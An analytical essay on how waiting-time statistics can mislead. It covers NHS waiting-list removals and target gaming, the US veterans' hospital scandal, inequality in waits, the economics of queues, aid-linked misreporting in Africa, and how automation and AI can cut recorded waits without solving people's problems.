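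A patient's waiting time starts with a referral, usually from a family doctor, to a service led by a senior specialist. It ends when treatment begins. According to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026), it also ends without treatment if the patient or doctor chooses to monitor the condition instead, the doctor decides against treatment, or the patient declines treatment or dies.

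The waiting list counts cases, and some people have more than one. In March 2026 it held 7.1 million cases, involving about 6.0 million people. The official standard is that at least 92 percent of cases should have been waiting no more than 18 weeks. The NHS last met it about ten years ago. The government has promised to meet it again by March 2029. Its interim target for March 2026 was 65 percent, and the result was 65.3 percent.

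By September 2026 the list had grown to 7.38 million cases, with a median wait of 12.2 weeks, according to *NHS backlog data analysis* by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union.

| | Median wait so far (weeks) | Waiting 18 weeks or less |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 14.3 | 57% |
| March 2010 | 5.2 | 91% |
| March 2019 | 6.9 | 86% |
| March 2024 | 14.9 | 57% |
| March 2025 | 13.8 | 60% |
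| March 2026 | 11.3 | 65% |
| September 2026 | 12.2 | 66% |

The Health Foundation, a think tank, projects that if recent trends continue, 92 percent of patients will be treated within 35 weeks in 2029, rather than within the target of 18 weeks (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*).

These figures describe people who are still waiting. A median of 11.3 weeks means that half of the cases had been on the list for less than 11.3 weeks so far, not that half of patients were treated within that time. Suppose 100 patients join a hospital's list every week and each waits exactly 19.5 weeks. The list then holds 1,950 cases at any moment. Of these, 1,800 (92.3 percent) have been there for less than 18 weeks, so the hospital meets the standard even though it treats nobody within 18 weeks.

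Until 2015 the NHS also had standards for completed waits, which would have detected this. It dropped them partly because they penalised hospitals for treating people who had already waited too long. That was a reasonable objection to using them as targets, but completed waits are still worth reading alongside the waiting list.

The size of the list is an even poorer guide to how long people wait. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found three months in different years when the list held about 4 million cases. The share of those cases that had waited 18 weeks or less was 59 percent in one month, 71 percent in another and 90 percent in the third. A hospital that treats many people can have a long list that moves quickly.

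A surge in demand can temporarily raise the percentage of cases within 18 weeks, because every new case starts at zero weeks. If 62 of 100 cases are within 18 weeks and 20 new cases are added, the share rises to 82 of 120, or 68 percent, although the hospital has more cases to treat with the same staff.

### Cases that leave without a record

An unreported removal is a case that leaves the list without a recorded treatment or other recorded completion. Hospitals don't report these cases, so statisticians have to work out the number from the other figures. The formula in NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* is:

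Unreported removals = list at start + new cases − completed cases − list at end

Suppose 100 people are waiting at the start of a month, 40 join, and the hospital treats 35. The list should then hold 105. If it holds 95, 10 people have left without a recorded completion.

The formula doesn't show what happened to the 10. Some may have had their operations. Hospitals have to submit each month's data by the 13th working day of the next month, and they may count only treatments completed in the month they are reporting. If a clerk finds in May that a patient had surgery in March, the hospital takes the case off the list, but the surgery doesn't appear in May's completions. Other cases are duplicates, or referrals to a hospital that doesn't perform the operation. A patient who misses a first appointment can also be removed. Some patients may still need treatment and not know that they are off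 the list.

### Meeting the target without treating anyone

Suppose 62 of the 100 people on a hospital's waiting list have waited no more than 18 weeks, and the target is 65 percent. The hospital then removes five of the other 38 from the list without treating them. Now 62 of the remaining 95 are within 18 weeks, which is 65.3 percent, so the hospital meets the target.

The new figure is right, and the old one was wrong, if the five had already had their operations elsewhere. But the published statistics would look the same if they still needed treatment, in which case the new figure would be wrong.

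To raise its share from *p* to a target *t* by removing only long waits, a hospital must remove 1 − *p*/*t* of its list. In February 2026 the national share was 62.6 percent, so reaching 65 percent this way would have meant removing 3.7 percent of the list, or around 270,000 cases. Going from 65.3 to 92 percent would mean removing 29 percent, or about 2 million cases. Removing long waits can therefore be enough to meet a nearby target, but is very unlikely to be enough to meet the 2029 standard.

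The percentage also improves slightly whenever someone who has waited more than 18 weeks dies before treatment, whatever the cause. In *NHS: Waiting Lists*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Karin Smyth (2026) reports that 77,874 cases left the list in 2025 because the patient died before treatment. She notes that many of the deaths will have had nothing to do with the condition for which the patient was waiting to be treated.

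A hospital could also make a long wait look shorter by splitting it in two. If it removes a patient from the list after 40 weeks and her family doctor refers her again, the clock restarts at zero. Ten weeks later, her recorded wait is short, although she has been waiting for almost a year.

### The record for 2025–26

In the year to March 2026, 21.8 million cases left the waiting list, and 3.18 million of them, or 14.6 percent, were unreported removals. Meanwhile, the government was paying the NHS to validate its lists. In validation, staff look for duplicates and errors, ask patients whether they still want treatment, and sometimes review whether they still need it.

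The best account of the payments is *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). Stuart Andrew, the opposition's health spokesman, sent it to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which published it. It is partisan, but most of it summarises ministers' answers. NHS England paid £32.5 million for validation over the year. Hospitals received £33 for each clock stop above an agreed baseline. Some newspapers wrongly implied that hospitals were paid for every patient they removed. If all the money was paid at that rate, it covered about 986,000 clock stops above the baseline.

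The £33 payment is the same whether or not the patient has been treated, and treating someone costs far more than closing a case, so hospitals have an incentive to remove patients from the list without treating them. The payment is small next to the cost of an operation and may be a fair price for a clerk's time, but the incentive would get stronger if AI made checking almost free. A hospital could use software to message everyone on its list each month and remove those who don't reply. The people least likely to reply may be those who are ill, have moved or don't read English well.

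According to the Press Association analysis in Newswav's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients*, unreported removals rose from 261,553 in February 2026 to 351,835 in March, the month of the deadline. The March figure was nearly 100,000 above the average of the previous 12 months. *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*, from HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, reports that experts think this record spike caused most of the month's improvement.

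In March, 1.95 million new cases joined the waiting list and hospitals recorded 1.71 million completions, so the list should have grown by about 242,000. Instead, it fell by 110,000 because of unreported removals. If these removals had stayed at their average for the previous year, the list would have shrunk by only about 10,000.

The extra removals explain less of the rise in the percentage. On the assumption least favourable to the NHS, that all 100,000 had waited more than 18 weeks, the share within 18 weeks would have been 64.4 percent had they stayed on the list. The extra removals could therefore have made the difference between missing the target and meeting it, but they explain at most 0.9 points of the 2.7-point increase since February. Some of the rest came from real work. According to the Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026), hospitals' "sprints" before such deadlines often consist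 of additional evening and weekend clinics.

The list grew again in April, as Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) reported. By September the list was about 4 percent longer than in March, and the number of cases waiting more than a year had risen from 94,000 to 116,000.

### How much of the fall came from removals

The list shrank by 312,000 cases over the year to March 2026. How much of this fall came from unreported removals depends on how many removals are considered normal. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, calculated that there were about 245,000 a month in the previous two years. The monthly average for 2025–26 was 265,000. If the earlier average is taken as normal, there were roughly 245,000 extra removals over the year, equal to about three quarters of the fall in the list.

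Other estimates are lower. Vibe 107.6's *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* attributes just under a fifth of the improvement over the government's first 18 months to non-clinical activity. In some months removals don't seem to have mattered much. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* found that unreported removals were not particularly high in November 2025, when the list fell by 87,000, although the press attributed that fall to validation.

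Watson and Fisher also point out that in May 2025 hospitals recorded only 86 completions for every 100 new referrals. They conclude from the NHS's own data that it was treating fewer patients than doctors were referring. This is probably too strong, because some of the missing 14 were patients whose treatment the hospital recorded too late to count. But they are right that a shorter list doesn't necessarily mean the NHS is meeting more need.

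HSJ reports that Wes Streeting, as health secretary, called an earlier fall in the waiting list "not a coincidence" and credited the government's management of the NHS.

### The government's reply

The government and NHS England make several points in reply. More than 85 percent of removals are completed cases, and hospitals recorded 18.6 million of those in 2025–26, the most ever. Unreported removals averaged 281,000 a month, or 17 percent of all removals, between October 2015 and the pandemic, and have averaged 14 percent since 2021. Cleaning a list is a routine and legitimate part of running it, and validation differs from unreported removals because hospitals record some of the cases they close this way as completions. The rules also require a doctor to agree before a hospital returns a patient to the family doctor, and the hospital must write to both the patient and the family doctor.

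NHS England also matched a sample of unreported removals to other hospital records and found that they closely resemble ordinary completions:

| 2025 | Unreported removals | Reported completions |
|---|---|---|
| Patient started treatment | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
| Patient missed the first appointment | 11% | 1% |
| At least some hospital appointment or admission | 73% | 87% |

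The historical comparison is the strongest part of the reply. If hospitals were removing far more patients than before, we would expect the annual figure to be well above its old level, but it is lower. Even in March 2026, unreported removals were 17 percent of the total, the same as the average before the pandemic. But for most of that earlier period the list was growing, so nobody was citing a fall in it as evidence of success. A steady flow of unexplained removals matters more when ministers want to take credit for a small change in the list.

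A minister told the House of Commons in June 2026 that more than 85 percent of removals from the waiting list resulted from patient care. In a written answer a few days later, Smyth explained that completed cases can include decisions not to treat and patients who decline. A consultation that finds surgery unnecessary is care, and often good care, but it is not treatment. In NHS England's table, only half of reported completions were patients starting treatment, so it is false that 85 percent of the people who left the list got treatment.

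The table also suggests that more people may be leaving the list without care among reported completions than among unreported removals, which critics have focused on. If its percentages hold for the whole of 2025–26, up to 2.4 million reported completions and up to 860,000 unreported removals involved no recorded appointment or admission. Both figures are upper limits, because the matching leaves out scans and other tests and can't connect every appointment to a case.

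There is also little evidence on the reasons for removal. For unreported removals, the first three rows of the table are based on about 113,000 cases with a valid code, fewer than one in 25. Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS ‘sprint’* calls the new breakdown a step towards transparency but notes that it covers only a snapshot of some patients. The think tank accepts that cleaning the list is legitimate, but in *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* (2026) it asks the government to make clear when cleaning plays a big part in a fall in the waiting list.

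The government can't currently do that because the health department holds no central count of the cases that hospitals removed through validation, even though it paid for the work. It had also not estimated whether the money was well spent.

### What the regulator found

The Office for Statistics Regulation checks whether official figures in the United Kingdom are trustworthy. Its report *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), the first formal review of the waiting-time statistics since 2009, let them keep their official accreditation. The review found that the public had too little information to judge the scale of unreported removals from the waiting list or to know how to interpret them. It asked NHS England to explain these removals and reduce their number, but did not accuse anyone of manipulation.

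In a letter to Andrew that summer, the Office for Statistics Regulation said the statistics don't clearly distinguish patients who got treatment from those who left the list without it. It said they also don't show whether a hospital later put someone back on the list, and give little information about how changes in the way doctors refer patients affect comparisons over time.

In response, NHS England now publishes the number of unreported removals every month. Its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* announced that a study of the reasons for them would run in the summer and autumn of 2026. Anyone could already have calculated the monthly number from data published since 2015, but few people outside the field knew it existed.

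### Targets in the 2000s

From 2001, the government gave each hospital in England a public rating of zero to three stars, based heavily on waiting times. Several chief executives of hospitals with no stars lost their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the system as "targets and terror" in a 2006 study.

The reported figures improved impressively, but there was also plenty of gaming of the targets. Government auditors reported in 2001 that nine NHS organisations had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Later spot checks found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 hospital organisations. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, and some kept people in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and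 delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost some of their sight as a result.

An audit of the waiting list would not have detected the harm in Bristol, because the new patients did get their appointments. Bevan and Hood wanted the government to leave some uncertainty about exactly what it would measure and to pay for independent checks, but they did not conclude that it should abandon targets.

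Carol Propper and her co-authors checked whether waits really fell by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same targets and sanctions. The share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The size of the effect depended on which Scottish data they used, since the published figures left some patients out, but they found an effect with both sets. In a second paper, in 2010, they found no sign that English hospitals had reduced long waits by neglecting other work or discharging patients in worse health.

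The two lines of research are compatible. Bevan and Hood show that some hospitals cheated, and Propper's comparison suggests that cheating was not the main reason for the improvement. NHS spending was also growing very fast at the time, though Propper's comparison was designed to allow for differences in resources between hospitals. The median wait fell from 14.3 weeks in August 2007 to 5.2 weeks in March 2010, and it is hard to believe that paperwork produced a fall that large. There is more reason to doubt the improvement in 2025–26, when money was tighter and the change was much smaller.

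### The veterans' hospitals

The United States had a worse experience. Its Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs public hospitals for military veterans, aimed to give patients an appointment within 14 days and based managers' bonuses partly on the results.

The clock started on the date the patient wanted to be seen, which the booking clerk entered. If the first free appointment was three months away, the clerk could enter the day of the appointment as the date the patient wanted, making the recorded wait zero. Some staff kept patients on paper or in private files instead of on the official electronic list, so those patients' clocks never started.

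The scandal broke in Phoenix, Arizona, in the spring of 2014. The hospital had reported that new patients waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment. The department's inspector general examined 226 cases and found an average of 115 days. About 1,700 waiting veterans were not on the official list. A national audit then found that 13 percent of scheduling staff had been told to enter a false desired date. The auditors judged that the 14-day target could not have been met with the resources available. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned at the end of May.

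Early news reports said 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspector general confirmed that patients had died and found serious failures of care, but could not conclude that the delays caused the deaths.

There is no evidence of anything similar in England today. The American clerks falsified the start of the wait, while most English concerns are about how it ends. But the incentive is uncomfortably similar, because in both cases the people who kept the record gained when the number improved. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both apply to this situation. The Phoenix figures also looked excellent until someone compared them with individual patients' files. England could run a similar check by telephoning a random sample of a few thousand patients removed from the list each quarter and asking whether they had been treated and whether they still needed treatment. This would cost a small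 fraction of £32.5 million.

### Poorer patients wait longer

Even an accurate average can't show whether patients wait equally long. Mauro Laudicella, Luigi Siciliani and Richard Cookson studied people who had hip replacements on the NHS in 2001, and grouped them by the income and education levels of their neighbourhoods. Patients from the poorest two fifths of neighbourhoods by income waited about 7 percent longer than those from the richest fifth, or nearly two weeks longer on a six-month wait. The gap by education was larger, with patients from the best-educated fifth of neighbourhoods waiting 14 percent less than those from the bottom three fifths.

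Most of the difference was between patients of the same hospital, so it did not arise from richer people living near better hospitals. Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain it either. Better-off patients may be more likely to phone and complain, or find it easier to accept an appointment at short notice, but the study could not test such explanations directly.

Zack Cooper and colleagues found in 2009 that by 2007 the gap in waiting times between patients from poor and rich areas had largely disappeared for hip and knee replacements and cataract surgery, and that patients from poor areas sometimes waited less. A possible explanation is that waits were falling fast at the time, and patients gain less by pushing for earlier treatment when waits are short. If so, a falling average wait also suggests that access is becoming fairer.

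The gap between the most and least deprived areas seems to have reopened when waits grew. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found that during the pandemic about 7 percent of patients in the most deprived areas had waited more than a year, compared with 4 percent in the least deprived. In July 2025 NHS England began publishing the waiting list broken down by deprivation, ethnicity, age and sex. In the first figures, 3.1 percent of patients from the most deprived areas had been waiting more than a year, compared with 2.7 percent from the least deprived. That gap is small, and the differences between places are larger. The Health Foundation reports that in March 2026 the share of cases within 18 weeks ranged from 53 to 74 percent across England's local health boards.

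All these comparisons classify people by neighbourhood. They probably understate the gap between rich and poor individuals, because many poor people live in rich areas and many rich people live in poor ones. Removals from the waiting list may also hide part of the gap. People from poorer areas miss more hospital appointments, often because of work, childcare or transport. A patient who misses a first appointment can lose her place on the list, and if she had waited a long time, the recorded waits in her area then get shorter.

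### When richer patients leave the queue

The official figures also do not cover people who pay to be treated elsewhere. LBC reports that Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, warned that the share of people paying for private care had "increased significantly" over two years and that this could produce a "two-tier" system.

Suppose that each household in the five-household example needs one operation, and the public hospital can do one every four weeks. The patients wait 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 weeks, an average of 12. The richest household is third in line, but goes to a private hospital and has its operation at once. If the private surgeon would not otherwise have worked for the NHS, the other four wait 4, 8, 12 and 16 weeks, an average of 10. Nobody is worse off, and two of the four are treated sooner. This is an improvement under the "no loss" meaning of fairness, but the gap in waiting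 times between rich and poor has widened even though the average wait has fallen.

If the surgeon instead takes the time from the public hospital's first slot, the other four patients wait 8, 12, 16 and 20 weeks, and their average wait rises from 12 weeks to 14. The real effect is somewhere between these cases. The BMA notes that the NHS and private hospitals largely draw on the same doctors.

An AI boom could lead more people to pay for private treatment by making some households much richer while the supply of surgeons stays about the same. The official average wait might fall for years as richer patients left the list. Those patients would then have less reason to vote for spending on a service they no longer used, and waits could get longer for everyone still on the list. Including private patients' actual waits in the statistics would show the difference between the two groups. A health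 service can do this only if private hospitals have to report when each patient first sought help.

### Patients whose clock never starts

The waiting list can also shrink because fewer people join it. Suppose family doctors want to refer 100 patients a month to a hospital that can see 80, so the list grows by 20 a month. The hospital then introduces an AI system that reads every referral and turns away 25 a month, with advice for the family doctor. Now 75 patients join each month, and the list shrinks by 5.

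If the system is right about all 25 patients, this is the kind of gain AI should bring, because they avoid a pointless trip and others are seen sooner. If it is wrong about five, then five people who need a specialist are not waiting to see one, yet the list shrinks by the same amount. These patients don't count as unreported removals, because the formula starts with the cases that joined the list, and theirs never did.

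The percentage of cases within 18 weeks would fall at first, because AI triage would keep some new cases off the list. If 62 of 100 cases are within 18 weeks and triage keeps out 10 new ones, the share falls to 52 of 90, or 58 percent. A hospital that cared only about the percentage would have some reason not to use AI triage, even when it works well, while one that cared about the size of the list would have reason to use it too much.

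This already happens without AI. Since 2025 the NHS has paid family doctors £20 each time they ask a specialist for advice before deciding whether to refer a patient. The government said such requests had diverted 660,000 treatments from hospitals in the second half of 2024. Many of those patients were probably better off, but the waiting-time statistics can't show whether they were. Watson and Fisher describe a different gap, in which some referrals go onto a separate list because the hospital has no free appointments, and the booking system drops them after 180 days if nobody acts. Hospitals are supposed to include these patients in their waiting-time data but don't always.

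Whether a decision made by software can be checked later depends on where in the process the software is used. Some English hospitals use DERM, which assesses photographs of suspicious skin marks and can rule out cancer without a dermatologist looking at the picture. When a family doctor has already referred the patient, the waiting time is being measured, and a discharge by the software leaves a record. If the same software ran in a pharmacy or on the patient's phone and advised against seeing a doctor, there would be no referral and no record.

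Measuring waits from the patient's first request for help, whether to a person or a machine, would close most of this gap. It would also immediately lengthen official waiting times, so a health secretary is unlikely to choose it shortly before a deadline. An easier step would be to follow everyone whom a triage system turns away and publish how many end up in hospital with the same problem within six months, separately for rich and poor areas. This figure would also begin to cover the time people spend trying to get care before any hospital has a record of them.

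## The total time people spend getting a service

The total time people spend getting a service is all the hours they put in from first seeking it until their need is met. This includes time spent travelling, filling in forms and coming back when something goes wrong. Providers usually record only one wait, such as the weeks between a referral and an operation or the minutes before someone answers the phone.

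Suppose a woman wants to renew a disability benefit. She spends 90 minutes on the form, rides a bus to the office, waits 40 minutes and learns that a document is missing. She goes home, returns another day with the document, waits 15 minutes and goes home again. If each bus ride takes 50 minutes, she spends 5 hours and 45 minutes in total, but the office records only two waits that average 27.5 minutes.

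The number of days a service takes also matters, but it is a separate quantity from the time people spend getting it. A passport that takes three weeks to arrive by post uses very little of anyone's time. But every day of delay hurts someone who has no income until a benefit is approved, even if she never stands in a queue.

### Diaries and travel maps

The best data on time spent come from diaries. In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers phone people and go through the previous day with them, activity by activity. According to *Socialization, Relaxation, and Leisure across the Day by Social Determinants of Health*, the interview is a conversation that accounts for all 1,440 minutes, not a set of scripted questions about particular activities. Waiting for a service has its own codes. People have little reason to exaggerate their waiting time, since nobody has asked them whether they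 wait too long.

A diary covers a single day, so it can't connect a first visit to a second or show whether the need was met. It also records only the main activity, so if a parent cooks dinner while on hold, it usually counts that time as cooking.

Researchers estimate travel time with maps. They divide the world into squares about a kilometre wide and give each square a travel speed based on its roads, slope and vegetation. A computer then finds the quickest route from every square to the nearest clinic. Daniel Weiss and colleagues used this method in 2020 to estimate that 9 percent of the world's people live more than an hour from a hospital or clinic by motor vehicle, and 43 percent live more than an hour away on foot.

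A simpler measure, the World Bank's rural access index, is the share of rural people who live within 2 kilometres of an all-season road, roughly a 25-minute walk. Vehicles can use such a road all year, apart from short interruptions in bad weather. The first global estimate, in 2006, was 68 percent, which left about a billion people beyond that distance. The index is hard to fake because roads show up in satellite images, but a new road raises the index even if no bus uses it and the clinic it leads to has no nurse.

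### Poorer Americans wait longer

*Examining inequality in the time cost of waiting* (Stephen Holt and Katie Vinopal, 2023) used 17 years of American time-use diaries to compare people with low and high incomes. Low-income people were 3 percentage points more likely to wait when they used a service, and those who waited did so for 12 minutes longer than high-income people. Most people don't wait for any service on a given day, so the average gap is only about a minute a day, or six hours a year. Differences in family obligations, education, working hours and travel time did not explain the gap.

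Hall and Thiele (2025), in *A comment on "Examining Inequality in the Time Cost of Waiting"*, reran the analysis and found two minor coding errors and five places where the code did not match the article's description. The basic gap in waiting time between income groups held up. The gap after adjusting for people's other characteristics held up in only some versions of the analysis, and they judged the results on race not robust. In *Response to Replication of Examining Inequality in the Time Cost of Waiting* (2025), Holt and Vinopal accept that they mishandled missing incomes but say that fixing this barely changes the estimates. They attribute the remaining differences to Hall and Thiele's broader definition of waiting, which includes more leisure and entertainment.

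The reply is fairly convincing on income, since the study was not about queues at theme parks. The unadjusted gap is also more relevant to whether gains are shared, because a cleaner whose inflexible job makes her wait longer still loses that time. But six hours a year is less than one working day, which is small next to the income losses in the five-household example. The average probably includes a minority of people who lose whole days.

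Briceno-Mosquera and Mastracci (2025), in *Gauging the Gap*, looked only at government services, using the same survey for 2003 to 2022. Black people waited 1.7 times as long as white people, and Hispanic people 1.6 times as long. Unemployed people, people without a partner and people with more children at home also waited longer. They suggest that administrative procedures may treat racial groups differently. The groups may also need different services, and a benefits office can have longer queues for everyone than a passport office. The ratios also come from a small part of a large survey, because few people deal with a government office on any one day.

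Time in government waiting rooms is one part of what researchers call administrative burden, which also includes the work of finding out what you are entitled to and proving it, and the stress this causes. *Experiences of administrative burden in context* (2025) surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Mexico, South Korea and Denmark. Americans and Mexicans reported spending considerably more time dealing with government than people in the other three countries.

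### Why a queue should favour the poor

Some economists have defended queues as fair, even though they waste time. *Markets, Queues, and Taxes* (Ooghe, 2019) traces the argument to a 1971 article by Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman, who wrote that "time is more equally distributed than money". Everyone has 24 hours in a day, and a low earner loses less in wages than a high earner for each hour spent in a queue.

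The longest time someone will queue for something equals its value to them divided by their hourly wage. Suppose a permit is worth $40 to a cleaner who earns $10 an hour and $100 to a lawyer who earns $60 an hour. If the government sells the permit for $60, only the lawyer buys it. If it gives the permit to anyone who queues for two hours, only the cleaner gets it, because she would wait up to four hours and the lawyer would wait up to 1 hour and 40 minutes.

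Yoram Barzel pointed out in 1974 that a queue can also favour the rich. If the permit is worth $300 to the lawyer, she will wait up to five hours, which is longer than the cleaner will. A queue therefore favours the poor only if the value people place on the service rises more slowly than their wages. That is plausible for basic food but much less so for things such as university places.

Ooghe goes further and argues that redistribution doesn't need queues. When a lawyer pays a tax, someone else can receive the money, but nobody receives the hours she spends in a queue. He proves that the government should never make anyone queue if it sets taxes optimally and people differ only in how much they can earn. Those are strong assumptions. For example, a legislature that won't raise taxes on the rich may still keep a free clinic open.

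*Equitable screening* (Tokarski, 2024) finds that a government relying on fees alone or queues alone will almost never give equal amounts of a good to people who deserve it equally, because fees favour the rich and queues favour the poor. The government can give them equal amounts by letting people choose between combinations of the two, such as a $50 fee with a short wait or no fee with a long one.

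### Why the data often show the reverse

The theory assumes that rich and poor people stand in the same queue, that an hour costs each of them their hourly wage, and that nobody can buy the service elsewhere. All three assumptions often fail. *Social Inequities Reflected in Wait Times* (Hartley 2023) describes Holt and Vinopal's explanations for unequal waits. Salaried employees can often see a doctor during paid hours, while hourly workers lose pay. Richer people can have food delivered or hire someone to look after a parent. Poorer people also need government agencies more often.

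When everyone uses the same service, the gap can disappear. *Impact of Socio-demographic Characteristics on Time in Outpatient Cardiology Clinics* examined more than 20,000 visits and found that poorer patients spent no longer in the clinic than others. In Spain's public system, however, better-educated patients waited less to see a specialist, according to *Waiting times in healthcare*, although the difference was mostly among shorter waits and was not clear among the longest.

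Letting people pay to skip the queue can make things worse for those who don't. Suppose an office can serve 60 people a day and 100 want the service. The free queue grows until the wait reaches 40 minutes and 40 people give up. The office then opens a paid fast lane, and 25 people use it, including 10 who used to give up. That leaves only 35 free places for the other 45 people who were willing to wait 40 minutes, so the free queue gets longer until another 10 give up.

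*The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues* (Corvalan, 2025) proves a general version of this result. High earners gain from the fast lane and low earners lose. Middle earners pay for it but would prefer the old single queue, so a busy fast lane doesn't show that its customers are glad it exists. Corvalan assumes that capacity is fixed. If the office spent the fees on more staff, everyone could gain.

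### Valuing an hour

Economists often value time at a person's wage, which makes a poor person's hour worth less. Suppose a city can afford only one of two projects. A bus route would save 10,000 hours for people who earn $15 an hour, and a road junction would save 4,000 hours for people who earn $50. At those wages, the time saved is worth $150,000 for the bus route and $200,000 for the junction, so the city builds the junction, even though the bus route would save 6,000 more hours.

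Using the same value for an hour of everyone's time avoids this. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, values local personal travel at half of the national median hourly income. A measure of shared gains is simpler if it counts hours without converting them into dollars.

A fee can be converted into the hours a person must work to pay it, as with time prices, and added to the time the service takes. If a service takes two hours and costs $60, the total is six hours for a cleaner who earns $15 an hour and three for a lawyer who earns $60. Any pay the cleaner loses by attending should be added to the fee. For people without a wage, a statistical office should report the hours and the money separately.

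### When money follows the report

The records that providers already keep of their users are an unreliable basis for measuring access. The best evidence comes from Africa, where *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared official figures on schools and vaccines with household surveys and found that the official figures exaggerated progress where money depended on them.

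In the 1990s and 2000s, many African governments replaced primary school fees with a grant to schools for each pupil. The Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013) explains how this changed incentives in Kenya. Head teachers who reported more pupils now got more money and more teachers, while parents answering a survey gained nothing by exaggerating.

The table shows changes in the percentage of children enrolled in primary school, from Sandefur and Glassman's slides.

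| | Official change (points) | Survey change (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | +17.8 | −3.6 | 21.4 |
| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | +16.9 | +1.9 | 15.0 |
| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | +36.9 | +38.1 | −1.2 |
| Average, African countries | +12.9 | +9.8 | 3.1 |
| Average, other countries | +3.8 | +4.5 | −0.8 |

Across 46 surveys in 21 countries, the gap between official and survey figures for enrolment grew by about 10 percentage points after fees ended, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 17 points, because only 14 of the countries had the repeated surveys needed to measure changes. Abolishing fees can also cause a real and enormous increase in enrolment, as it did in Tanzania, where the official figures were accurate.

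Kenya's official enrolment rate rose by 18 points, from 56 percent in 1998 to 74 percent in 2003, while the rate based on surveys of parents did not increase (82 percent in 1998 and 79 percent in 2003). Because the official rate was lower than the survey rate in both years, the evidence of misreporting comes from the growth in the official rate. Part of that growth may have come from schools that had previously reported too few pupils.

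Starting in 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, checked these reports against surveys. Governments in the programme had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, but based on that estimate it owed about $150 million. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100 percent, while coverage in the surveys was closer to 50 percent.

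Sandefur and Glassman compared the rewarded vaccine with measles vaccination, for which Gavi paid no such bonus. After 2000, the gap between official figures and surveys grew more for the rewarded vaccine than for measles. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that the payments led 41 African countries to overstate coverage by about 5 percent. This is closer to Lim and colleagues' result than it sounds, because a small error in coverage can double a small improvement. If true coverage rises from 70 to 73.5 percent and a government overstates it by 5 percent, the government reports 77 percent and gets paid for twice as many additional children as were actually vaccinated.

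Gavi suspended the payments while experts reviewed the findings, and pointed to an independent evaluation that found the programme had helped raise vaccination rates. The findings and the evaluation can both be right, since 7.4 million additional children is a real achievement.

Governments misled donors in the vaccine case, and schools misled governments in the school case. The remedy for both is to ask the people who use the service. But surveys cannot replace administrative records. Kenya's ministry needs to know which of its 20,000 schools are short of teachers, and it can't learn that from a national sample. Sandefur and Glassman suggest designing surveys to check the records, which seems right. The surveys would become unreliable too if respondents' benefits came to depend on their answers.

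### An instant answer from a machine

AI could save people a lot of time. A farmer who lives three hours from a clinic could describe a rash to a chatbot and learn that it is harmless, or a carer could get help with a benefit form at midnight. But an AI system answers at once whether or not it helps, so the recorded wait drops to almost zero either way. In 2024 journalists at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses wrongly told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A tenant could have spent weeks dealing with the consequences of an answer the landlord got within seconds.

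The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, is the clearest recent case of a public body relying on automation while cutting staff. In early 2025 it said it planned to cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the average wait on its national phone line fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026. Call routing and voice-recognition software now handle 40 percent of calls.

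The Social Security Administration (SSA) counts a caller who immediately asks for a callback as having waited zero minutes. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) audited the agency's phone figures after Senator Elizabeth Warren raised concerns about them. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that callers who stayed on the line waited an average of 59 minutes, about 43 minutes more than the official average, and those who chose a callback waited an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes.

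These figures imply an official average of about 16 minutes. If every caller either held for 59 minutes or asked for a callback at once, almost three quarters must have chosen the callback, and the average time before speaking to someone was about 97 minutes. The calculation is rough because some people hold for a while before asking for a callback. A callback is much better than an hour on hold, because the caller can do something else while waiting. Counting it as zero is therefore nearly right as a measure of the time people spend, but it badly understates how long they wait for help.

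Neither the wait nor the share of calls handled by software shows whether the callers' problems were solved. Some callers may have got what they needed from the automated system, and others may have hung up and gone to an office. Waits at field offices fell by more than 30 percent over the same two years, which is some evidence that large numbers of frustrated callers did not go there instead. The average time to process a first disability claim also fell by 40 days, to roughly 195. That is closer to what applicants care about, but the agency turns down most first claims, and the average leaves out the extra time people spend appealing wrong decisions.

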